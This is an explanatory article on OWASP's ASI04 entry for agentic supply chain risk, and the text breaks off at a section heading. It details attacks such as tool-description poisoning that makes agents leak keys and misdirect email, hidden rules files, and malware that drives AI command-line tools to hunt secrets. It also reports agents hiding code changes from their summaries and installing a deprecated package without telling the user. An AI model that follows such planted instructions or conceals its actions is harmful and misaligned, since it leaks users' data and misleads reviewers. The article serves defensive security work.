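# Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: entry ASI04 in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

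## What ASI04 covers and how it relates to OWASP's list for LLM applications

Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities are security weaknesses that an AI agent takes on through components other people made, such as tools, plug-ins, prompts, models and even other agents. The name comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. In December 2025 OWASP published a similar list for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, and ASI04 covers the supply chain.

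### An agent that sends email

An agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out by calling tools. Suppose a company wants an agent that sends payment reminders. The model can write a reminder but can't send it, so a developer connects it to a mail service. Developers commonly do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The developer chooses an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through MCP, in this case a single tool for sending email. The developer installs it with one command from a package registry, a public store of software such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The company's machine then runs whatever code the package's author uploaded.

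When the agent starts, the server sends it a description of what the tool does and how to call it. The model reads this tool description alongside its other instructions and uses it to choose tools. So the company now depends on a stranger for both the code that handles its mail and the text that shapes what the model does. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, describes such components as "both software and guidance".

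Snyk describes a hypothetical attack on this set-up. A developer at a finance company searches a registry for a connector to Postmark, a commercial email service, and picks a look-alike with a polished description. Hidden text in the description presents an extra recipient as a compliance requirement, and the agent accepts it as configuration. The agent then starts sending copies of payment approvals outside the company, which raises no alarm because its job is to send email. Two more agents pick up the same connector because the registry has cached it as approved. The npm package postmark-mcp is a similar real case, but its own code did the secret copying, so the attack didn't depend on deceiving a model.

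### How OWASP made the list

OWASP (2025) credited the list to more than a year of research and input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. An expert review board then evaluated it. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), lists board members from the US standards body NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Oracle, among others. Some of the people involved also sell agent security, including a board member who is chief technology officer of Zenity. Much of the published commentary on ASI04 comes from vendors selling products to address it. Their accounts of the entry are useful, but their claims about its urgency warrant some scepticism.

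OWASP's agentic list is a guide to risks. Each entry has a description, examples, prevention tips, attack scenarios and references, according to *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (Berenstein, 2025). The entries don't give auditors a pass mark, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*, an unsigned reference page, notes that the list also has no certification mechanism, audit procedures or criteria for evidence. A company can use ASI04 to decide where to look for risks, but it has no agreed way to show that it complies.

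Cycode's vendor guide, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, says OWASP built the list from incidents in real systems, not from research projections. That is slightly overstated for ASI04. The only incident that the launch post links to the entry is a researcher's demonstration of an exploit of GitHub's MCP server. Other ASI04 cases, including postmark-mcp, affected real users.

### The definition and its examples

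Cox (2026), in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten*, quotes the published definition. The vulnerabilities arise when third parties provide the agents, tools and related artefacts in a system, and these may be malicious, compromised or tampered with in transit. OWASP then names the components it has in mind:

- models and their weights, and datasets
- tools and plug-ins
- other agents
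- the interfaces between them, meaning MCP and A2A (Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents)
- registries and update channels

Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, asks whether anyone can think of an agent with no third-party parts, and finds it hard to call ASI04 a single threat. The complaint is fair, because nearly every agent in use meets the first half of the definition. The entry therefore works better as a list of places to check than as a diagnosis. The wording is also too narrow in one respect. Cycode classifies a serious bug in mcp-remote, a connector package, under ASI04, although nobody had tampered with the package. A strict reader would say that a package with an honest mistake in it is neither malicious nor compromised, though it can do much the same damage to whoever installs it.

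In one example of ASI04, an agent fetches a prompt template from an outside source, and the template contains hidden instructions. In another, an attacker hides instructions in a tool description or in an agent card, the file in which an agent advertises what it can do. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04* calls this tool-descriptor injection and lists it alongside impersonation and typosquatting, where an attacker publishes a component under a name that users or agents will mistake for a trusted one.

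*package security problems for ai agents* (2026), a blog post that collects the list's package-related scenarios, gives two further examples. In the first, a compromised registry can serve tampered plug-ins with manifests that look properly signed, and the plug-ins spread widely because downstream systems trust the registry. In the second, a plug-in supplies an agent with background material from a third party's index, and an attacker gradually adds crafted entries to that index until the agent begins to leak data during normal use. The plug-in's code never changes, so a check of the package would find nothing wrong.

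OWASP's public draft of the entry, *ASI04*, differs from the published text and is less authoritative, but it lists more incidents. Besides postmark-mcp and the GitHub exploit, it cites the Amazon Q coding extension, the Nx package on npm, and AgentSmith, an attack in which a prompt from a public hub routed an agent's traffic through a proxy. The proxy's owner could read the data and alter the responses.

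### The supply chain that stays live

OWASP gives agents their own supply chain entry mainly because agents often put their capabilities together while running. In most software, the team largely settles the dependencies before release. Agents often discover tools, load prompts and bring in other agents in the middle of a task, so their supply chain can keep changing after deployment. In the email example, a user might ask the agent to send text messages as well. If the agent can search a registry by itself, it may find and install a second server that no one at the company has reviewed. Even a reviewed server can later start sending different descriptions. Snyk points out that such a change can alter an agent's behaviour without any difference showing up in the code.

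How far this applies depends on how the agent is built. Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* applies the entry to Biotrackr, a health-tracking application. Its agent has 12 tools, all registered in the code, and Velida has fixed each of its packages to an exact version. Hardly anything is loaded at run time except the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), which comes from a configuration service. Anyone who edited the prompt directly in that service would change the agent at its next restart, and the edit would not appear in the commit history. A careful builder can reduce the live part of the supply chain to a few channels like this one, but probably can't eliminate it.

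There is also some doubt about how new live supply chains are. Cox calls them "virtually unprecedented in software", but *package security problems for ai agents* recalls that when a sabotaged release of the JavaScript library colors.js came out in 2022, projects with loose version rules picked it up automatically. On this view, agent platforms are repeating old package-management bugs, but faster, because agents install and run things before a person has had the chance to notice a problem. That seems closer to the truth than Cox's version, except that a package's description, which is only documentation in an ordinary program, can work as an instruction in an agent.

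OWASP adds that compromises can cascade from one agent or tool to the next. Cycode cites an analysis of the MCP specification in which researchers connected five MCP servers to a single agent and compromised one. Attacks succeeded 78.3 percent of the time, and in 72.4 percent of cases the compromise reached the operations of the other servers. These results suggest that the uncompromised servers offer limited protection against the compromised one, but they come from a test set-up and are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

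Some researchers use the term "supply chain" more broadly. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) examines "runtime supply chains" and points out that attackers can manipulate data sources, memory stores or tool interfaces without touching infrastructure or model weights. Under a definition this broad, every web page an agent reads would count as a supplier, and ASI04 would subsume several other entries in the Top 10.

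### Where ASI04 ends

For Velida, the question in ASI04 is whether the agent is "actually running the code you think it's running." OWASP covers related risks in separate entries. ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers content that redirects what an agent is trying to do. ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers harmful use of legitimate tools. ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, covers agents that generate or run unsafe code. Under the draft's rule, an agent's misuse of a sound tool it was granted falls under ASI02, while a tool that was poisoned or fake before the agent called it falls under ASI04.

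Four cases sort as follows.

| Case | Main entry | Reason | Where it overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool description with hidden instructions | ASI04 | The component was bad on arrival | ASI01, because the text redirects the agent |
| A genuine network tool that an attacker gets the agent to use for smuggling data out | ASI02 | The tool is sound and the use is harmful | ASI01, if planted text prompted the misuse |
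| A hostile web page that the agent reads during a task | ASI01 | The page is content, and nobody adopted it as a component | ASI05, if the agent runs code the page supplies |
| A malicious model file | ASI04 | A third party supplied the component | ASI05, if loading the file runs code |

Every row has an entry in the last column because the categories classify attacks by different criteria. ASI04 is based on where the problem originated, ASI01 on what happened to the agent's goal, and ASI02 and ASI05 on what the agent did. A single attack can have an origin, an altered goal and a harmful action, so it can fall under three categories.

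OWASP's own examples don't clearly separate ASI04 from other entries. The draft uses Amazon Q as its first ASI04 scenario, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of ASI02. One version of the draft lists a code-execution bug in AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, under ASI04, but the launch post lists it under ASI05. Berenstein's summary of the published list includes a look-alike name attack under ASI02, in which an agent calls a malicious tool named "report" instead of "report_finance".

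The GitHub exploit is the hardest of these examples to classify. The draft describes a malicious public tool with hidden instructions in its metadata, which would clearly be ASI04. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's co-lead, describes a GitHub tool whose output an attacker has shaped so that the agent mistakes it for instructions. Cycode treats the attack as a goal hijack that an over-broad access token made worse. If the slide deck or Cycode is right, the attack is more like the hostile web page than the poisoned description, and it was a poor example of ASI04 to use in the launch post.

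The choice of label affects which defenses a team uses. For ASI04, the team can remove a bad component or block it before the agent uses it. For ASI01 and ASI02, the team can't remove every source of harmful content, such as the web, so it has to limit what the agent may do with whatever it reads.

### LLM03:2025 and the malicious model file

OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list for software built on large language models, already had a supply chain entry, LLM03:2025. According to the draft of ASI04, the older entry is about how people build, fine-tune and publish models, and it typically deals with datasets, weights and adapters (small files of extra weights that modify an existing model). ASI04 instead covers how components are loaded, shared and trusted while an agent is operating.

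The published text does not separate ASI04 cleanly from LLM03. ASI04 covers components from both static and dynamic sources, and it explicitly includes models, weights and datasets. Anything in LLM03 can therefore also fall under ASI04, and the two entries differ mostly in setting.

Malicious model files on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models, are a good test case. Many models have circulated in file formats based on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to disk. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. A step can call a function with arguments that the file's author chose, so a malicious file can start a program on the user's machine before the model produces any output. The model may still work normally afterwards. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this because they store the model's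 numbers and a description of their layout, not steps to run.

A safe format doesn't prevent backdoors in the model's weights. Cox quotes an Anthropic paper, *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, on research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoors survived later safety training. Cox concludes that people should regard virtually every language model as compromised from the start. That goes further than the research, which shows that planting a backdoor takes few documents but not how often anyone has done it.

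Cox puts the number of known malicious models available on "major platforms" at 100 or more. This is a minimum, and it gives no rate without the number of models examined. SC Media reports that OWASP advises checking signatures and file hashes, verifying the publisher, and being wary of personal copies and of uploads with no clear author. A matching hash shows only that a file is the one its publisher released, so it offers little protection when the publisher is the attacker.

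If a data scientist downloads such a file and loads it on a laptop, that is an LLM03 problem, and no agent need be involved. It becomes an agent risk if the agent selects and downloads the model itself, for example when the email agent needs a model to read scanned invoices. It is also an agent risk if a person loads the file in a process that holds the agent's credentials, because the hostile code then gets access to the mailbox as well as the machine. A backdoor in the weights is more dangerous when the model does an agent's planning, because triggering it can cause tool calls, whereas in a chatbot it produces bad text that someone may or may not act on.

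### The 2026 list for LLM applications

OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of the LLM list in September, with expanded mappings to the agentic list. Supply chain dropped one place to LLM04:2026. OWASP also now distinguishes the model as a component, which people build, publish and download, from the model as an actor, which makes decisions and calls tools. In the Hugging Face case, the infected file concerns the model as a component, while what an agent later does with a backdoored model concerns it as an actor.

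OWASP also changed its ranking method. It tested its contributors' judgement against thousands of real incidents and used the results to adjust its priorities. Zenity's Michael Bargury, a member of the review board, says this is the first edition to compare the community's ranking with a large body of incidents. In his reading, the two agree most clearly on Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model more power than its task needs, which rose from sixth place to third.

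Supply chain's fourth place is therefore based on both expert opinion and recorded incidents, but OWASP's announcement does not give the weight of each. The agentic list came out nine months before this exercise, and the number in ASI04 does not measure how often such attacks occur.

OWASP also keeps separate lists for MCP and for agent skills. The MCP list has a narrower scope, the connection between an agent and its tools. Agent skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a particular kind of task.

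## Malicious and vulnerable code in the components agents install

Most of an agent's tools, like the mail server in the email example, are packages downloaded from a registry. A package runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, so it can usually read the same files and passwords as that person. When the author releases a new version, many set-ups install it automatically. An attacker can exploit the choice of a package, its installation or a later update, and an accidental bug can do similar damage.

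### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers one of the invented names, uploads malware under it and waits for a user or an agent to install it.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the main measurement of how often models invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then compared the packages the models named with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7 percent were invented. The rate was 5.2 percent for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for the open ones.

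Only about 7 percent of the output contained an install command. The researchers got most of the package names by asking the model which packages its code or the task needed, as a user might after hitting an error. The 19.7 percent therefore measures wrong answers and doesn't show how often anyone would have installed the packages.

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model produces it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39 percent it never did. In an earlier test, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing, and it drew 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Some of those downloads probably came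 from automated systems that copy or scan new packages.

Newer models invent package names less often on the whole. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. The models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. The one open model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others.

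Small open models are still far behind. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (August 2026) tested eight models, some of them very small. Their average package hallucination rate for Python was 24.7 percent without any defence and 11.5 percent when they received retrieved reference material. Counting Python's built-in modules as inventions would have raised the first figure to 32.3 percent, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

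Churilov also checked whether anyone was registering the invented names. Of 2,282 names, new owners had registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. All five models had invented the same 104 of these names, and an earlier list of the shared names had been public by accident since April. People registered the shared names at about the same rate as the unpublished ones, roughly 1 percent, though the test could have detected only a large difference. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to packages containing malware, which the registries later removed. Slopsquatting looks like a real attack that few people have used so far.

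Churilov didn't test agents that can look packages up, and their risk could be higher or lower. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself. If an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent has little reason to check again.

### Deprecated MCP servers

*AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by Glow Labs, which read transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing abandoned MCP servers. In one example, an agent that needed a server for GitHub chose an old reference server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. The Anthropic server's repository has a notice saying that it will receive no more security updates.

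Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which a deprecated server came up. In 98 percent of them, the agent seems to have filled in the old name from the model's training data, and in the other 2 percent the user asked for the package by name. These figures don't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers overall.

Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can make the agent start any program on the machine through prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The attack needs no approval beyond the one the user gave for web browsing. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use the flaws, but users have downloaded the deprecated packages more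 than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

Ordinary security software tends to miss these servers. Agents start them with npx, a command that downloads and runs an npm package, so the servers never appear in a project's list of dependencies. The flaws also have no CVE, the public vulnerability identifier that many scanners rely on. Asking the agent to check first may not help. In one session the agent looked up the package, got the message "This package is deprecated", and installed it anyway without telling the user.

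Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, told Zorz that model makers could update the information in their models, but that the cost makes this unlikely. Coding tool makers could block deprecated servers, though each would have to do so. Only the package owners can protect people who still use the old servers, and they have said they will not issue a fix from the archived repository.

### The postmark-mcp backdoor

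The unofficial npm package postmark-mcp let an agent send email through Postmark, and for fifteen versions it did only that. According to Koi, the security company that found the attack, a developer had copied the code of Postmark's own MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that put a hidden recipient on every email, sending a copy to the developer's server.

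The messages still reached their intended recipients, and the agent got the usual report of success. Security researchers call this a rug pull, a change that makes a component malicious after users have adopted it. Koi wrote to the developer, who didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. Copies that were already installed could keep leaking mail.

Postmark said it "had absolutely nothing to do with this package", had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident, and that its own service remained secure. Postmark says an attacker built up trust on purpose, while Koi leaves open the possibility that an honest developer later decided to add malicious code. The motive makes little difference to users. A careful review of the fifteenth version would have found no malicious code, but checking the publisher would have shown that it wasn't Postmark.

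The number of victims is unknown. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, and Koi gives 1,500 a week. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day by assuming that 20 percent of a week's downloads were in active use, that each of these 300 belonged to a different organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the number of downloads was measured, and a download doesn't necessarily represent a user.

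In a later case, the package name and publisher were both genuine, so checking the publisher would not have helped. OSV (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, lists as malicious three versions of the MCP server from Postman, an unrelated company that makes tools for software developers. The entry refers to reports on Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm by stealing developers' publishing credentials. Such records show that malicious MCP servers have reached public registries, but not what share of servers are malicious.

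### The Nx attack

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of it on npm. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, explains how. The project ran an automatic check on the titles of pull requests, which are code changes that anyone can propose. A mistake in the check meant that a command written in a title could run on GitHub's machines with the project's permissions. The attacker used this to start the project's publishing process with an altered script, which sent out the token that Nx used to publish on npm. With that token the attacker could skip the normal release process. The malicious versions stayed up for about four hours.

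The malware ran as soon as npm installed the package. It collected GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. It also checked whether the machine had an AI command-line tool from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If so, it started the tool with options meant to bypass permission prompts and told it to list files that might hold secrets. The malware then uploaded what it found to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

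*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that over 1,700 users had secrets leaked, including more than 2,000 different secrets that still worked. In a second wave, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. Victims were slow to react or didn't know about the leak, and almost 90 percent of the GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the first leaked files.

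The AI step attracted a lot of attention but added little. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), the company's first report, described it as succeeding in hundreds of cases. The later analysis looked at where it failed:

- About half of the victims had no AI tool installed, and some of the installed tools had no credit or weren't set up properly.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests.
- Gemini's default settings kept it inside its working folder in almost a quarter of its runs.
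- In many other runs the tool searched only the Nx folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

Wiz found that the AI tools got data out in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files leaked this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, so ordinary code stole most of the secrets. The attacker rewrote the request during the attack, and a version that described the job as penetration testing was refused more often. These results reflect the tools of mid-2025. A more capable agent would probably search better, but it might also refuse more often.

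OWASP's draft of ASI04 cites Nx, but the attack fits the entry only loosely. Nx is a developer tool, not part of an agent, and the malware also stole from people who had no agent. The attack does show that an agent with broad access to a machine is useful to any malware that reaches that machine.

### The two LiteLLM attacks

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many companies, and some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically as a dependency. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. That compromise had exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials, which the attackers used to upload directly to PyPI. Their malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and the keys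 that developers use to log in to servers.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM packages were available and how often they were downloaded. The best-known figure is 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, which Daniel Hnyk counted from PyPI's public data and Willison (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Hack*. LiteLLM similarly said the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figures are more reliable because it runs the registry and handled the quarantine, and Hnyk's count is probably partial. Neither download count is a count of victims, since automated build systems may download the same package many times a day.

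The malware spread quickly because so many systems automatically installed the newest version. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs did so. The first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, by which time the malware had probably been downloaded tens of thousands of times. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 percent of which had version rules that would have allowed the malicious release. Pinning, which fixes a component to one exact version or content hash, would have prevented its installation.

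LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack, but attackers got through again on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this second attack to a master key that the company had put in a public repository by mistake in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. The key opened an internal tool for running AI agents, where the attacker found a token that gave control of all LiteLLM's repositories on GitHub.

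This time LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. The Nx team had recognised its fake releases because they lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how a component was built. The October release had a genuine signature, so it gave no such warning. The package was on PyPI for about two hours, and Martin cites an estimate from Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

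### Bugs in mcp-remote and MCP Inspector

Some of the most serious flaws in MCP software were introduced by accident. The package mcp-remote connects an agent to an MCP server on another machine. If the server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser. Older versions passed the address to the operating system without checking it properly, so a malicious server could send one that the system would run as a command. The attack happened before the user logged in.

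This flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The code trusted a server's reply before the user had any reason to trust the server. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw by sanitizing the address before opening it.

Developers use MCP Inspector to test MCP servers. It consists of a web page and a helper program that starts servers on the developer's machine when it receives a request from the page. Before version 0.14.1, the helper accepted requests without checking where they came from, so a malicious website open in the developer's browser could send it requests that ran commands on the machine. This vulnerability is CVE-2025-49596, with a severity score of 9.4. The fixed version requires a secret token for each session and checks which website a request comes from.

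Both packages were genuine, so checking the name or publisher would have revealed no problem. The remedy was to update them. A team that had pinned every package to an old version would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases but kept these two bugs.

### The dispute over starting local servers

A related argument concerns the official MCP software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP programs. Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine, and the SDK starts them by running a command that the application supplies. On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security published an advisory on this behaviour in Anthropic's SDK. As LiteLLM summarises it, the component "runs whatever command it's handed". If an application lets outsiders supply the command, they can run any command they like on the machine hosting the application.

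One change to the SDK could protect the many applications that use it, including those whose developers forget to add their own checks. The argument against changing it is that this function is meant to start programs. The SDK can't distinguish a command the user wants from one an attacker has supplied, and a fixed list of permitted commands would stop some legitimate servers from working. On this view, any application that lets strangers choose the command is at fault.

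LiteLLM fixed the problem, identified there as CVE-2026-30623, in its own code. The vulnerable functions were those for adding a new MCP server and for testing one before adding it. Before the fix, an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key to use these functions. Now only an administrator can use them. An application can therefore fix the problem without waiting for the SDK to change, but each application has to do so separately.

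LiteLLM's case also shows why counts of exposed systems can mislead. Downloads of the SDK show how widely developers use it, and an internet scan can count the MCP servers anyone can reach, but neither measures how many applications let an outsider choose the command. A LiteLLM installation could have appeared in both counts even though an attacker would have needed a key to attack it this way.

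## Malicious instructions in tool descriptions, rules files and skills

The malicious versions of LiteLLM and postmark-mcp used code, but an attacker can sometimes get the same result with a few sentences of English, because an agent acts on the text that comes with its components.

A language model receives everything as one stream of text: the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, and any file or web page the agent opens. Willison writes that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". Labels mark where each part comes from, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, which makes a model less likely to obey an instruction in the wrong place but doesn't rule it out.

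When the model follows a planted instruction, the agent carries it out with its own permissions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a malicious skill can therefore use an agent's files, stored passwords and logged-in accounts without exploiting a software bug.

### Tool descriptions

Whoever writes an MCP server also writes its tool descriptions. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a description can influence the model before anyone has used the tool, because the model receives it as soon as the agent connects. Users often see only the tool's name or a short summary.

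Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning and demonstrated it on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read a private login key and a file of server settings, and to pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor's agent followed them. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the argument that contained the key.

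In a second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server that offered another adding tool. The adding tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's messages there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent never needed to call the adding tool, so a log of its actions would have listed only the trusted email tool. A company could review its email server thoroughly and still have its mail misdirected because of an unrelated server.

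Invariant Labs also warned that an attacker can carry out a rug pull by changing only a tool's description. In a separate demonstration that month, its researchers changed a description after approval to make an agent send a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker.

These attacks were staged by a company that sold protection against them. They show that such attacks can work, but not how often. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a larger test called MCPTox, which used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and 1,312 malicious test cases. Attacks on OpenAI's o1-mini succeeded 72.8 percent of the time. Acharya and Gupta attribute this to the model's skill at following instructions, which would mean that better models are easier to attack. One result from a small 2024 model is weak evidence for that, and for how vulnerable the models of late 2026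 are. MCPTox also didn't test rug pulls.

The risk of tool poisoning also depends on the application around the model. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, summarises a 2026 experiment that tried four kinds of tool poisoning on several MCP applications. Cursor was vulnerable to all four, which included reading sensitive files and running a remote script. Other applications fully or partly resisted some of the attacks.

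In August 2026 someone tried to plant a delayed version of this attack in real projects. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server that offered to format and summarise text. Its descriptions were harmless for the first three tool calls. The server then began returning instructions to search the user's machine for passwords and keys and to hide the search. A short test would have missed these instructions, but they had been in the server's published source code all along, where a careful reader could have found them.

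One GitHub account opened 23 pull requests in 74 minutes to add the server to other people's projects. None had been merged when Fogel's company, Pillar Security, reviewed them, and Fogel names no victims. The maintainers had closed 19, so ordinary human review seems to have worked well here.

### The GitHub MCP case

According to OWASP's draft, the malicious instructions in the GitHub exploit were in a tool's metadata. The original report, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), instead locates them in an issue, a public bug report that anyone with a GitHub account can file.

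In the demonstration, a user had one public repository and several private ones. The attacker planted malicious instructions in an issue on the public repository. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the instructions, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a public pull request. The test used Claude Desktop, which asks users to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to always allow such calls.

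Invariant Labs says the attack works with "fully trusted tools" and doesn't rely on a flaw in the server's code. The case therefore belongs under ASI01, and a team that followed OWASP's example might check GitHub's tool descriptions, find nothing wrong, and still be exposed to the attack.

GitHub (2025) later made its server check data going to and from public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, which blocks one kind of theft. But in Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent leaked the user's salary and plans to move to South America, which a scan for access tokens would not recognise.

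### Rules files and AGENTS.md

Coding agents also take instructions from files in the project they are working on. A rules file, commonly named AGENTS.md, might tell the agent which coding style to use. Team members write these files or copy them from public collections, and the agent typically reads them at the start of each session.

In March 2025, Pillar Security published an attack called the Rules File Backdoor. The attacker hides instructions in a rules file using Unicode characters that a model can read but people can't see on screen. In Pillar's demonstrations, Cursor and GitHub Copilot inserted a link to an attacker's script in a web page they were writing and didn't mention it to the user. The rules file stays in the project, so it can affect everyone who works on the project or copies it.

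Cursor told Pillar that users were responsible for managing the risk, and GitHub replied that users must review and accept Copilot's suggestions. Vendors can't know which rules a project should have, so this position is partly reasonable, but users can't review characters that their editor doesn't display. GitHub seems to have partly accepted this argument, because in May 2025 it began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text.

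A malicious package can write a rules file itself, so an attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to copy one. In April 2026 NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, showed this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A malicious software library checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, created an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and to leave the change out of its summary.

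OpenAI accepted the report but concluded that the attack added little to the risk of a compromised library, which can already run its own code. That is true on the machine where the library runs, but the AGENTS.md file also lets the attacker influence the code that the agent writes, which may reach other machines after the library is gone. A reviewer could still catch the attack by reading the change itself, but not by relying on the agent's summary.

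Attackers can also reach these files through text in a bug report. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers at Concordia University turned six issues from two open-source projects into 696 hostile variants. Attacks that targeted AGENTS.md succeeded 79 percent of the time. If a hostile issue leads an agent to edit its own instructions, a one-off prompt injection can affect every later session. The GitHub case would then become a supply chain problem after all, because the project itself would contain the hostile text.

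### Amazon Q and AgentSmith

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant with an extension for the VS Code editor. In July 2025 an attacker sent a pull request to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's automatic build system processed it. The build system held a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add code to the extension. The code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

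Amazon's release process let the malicious code through, and the altered extension was released as version 1.84.0 on 17 July. Amazon replaced it with a clean version, 1.85.0, about a week later. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the malicious code reached users, but a syntax error in it stopped it from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's systems. Amazon cancelled and replaced the exposed credentials, removed the code, and made it harder to extract tokens from the memory of its build service.

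Snyk considers the incident notable because the attacker targeted the agent's behaviour. But the attacker got in by a much more ordinary method, exploiting a badly configured build system, as in the Nx attack a month later, and only the last step depended on a prompt.

AgentSmith was a flaw in LangSmith, a platform for building and testing agents. LangSmith has a public hub where users share prompts and agents. The security company Noma found that someone could publish an agent there with their own proxy server in its settings. Anyone who tried the agent would send their prompts, files and model access key through that server. The attack didn't need a malicious prompt, so reading the shared prompt for suspicious instructions would not have revealed it. LangSmith's owner, LangChain, fixed the flaw in November 2024 and added a warning for people copying an agent with a custom proxy.

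### Malicious skills in marketplaces

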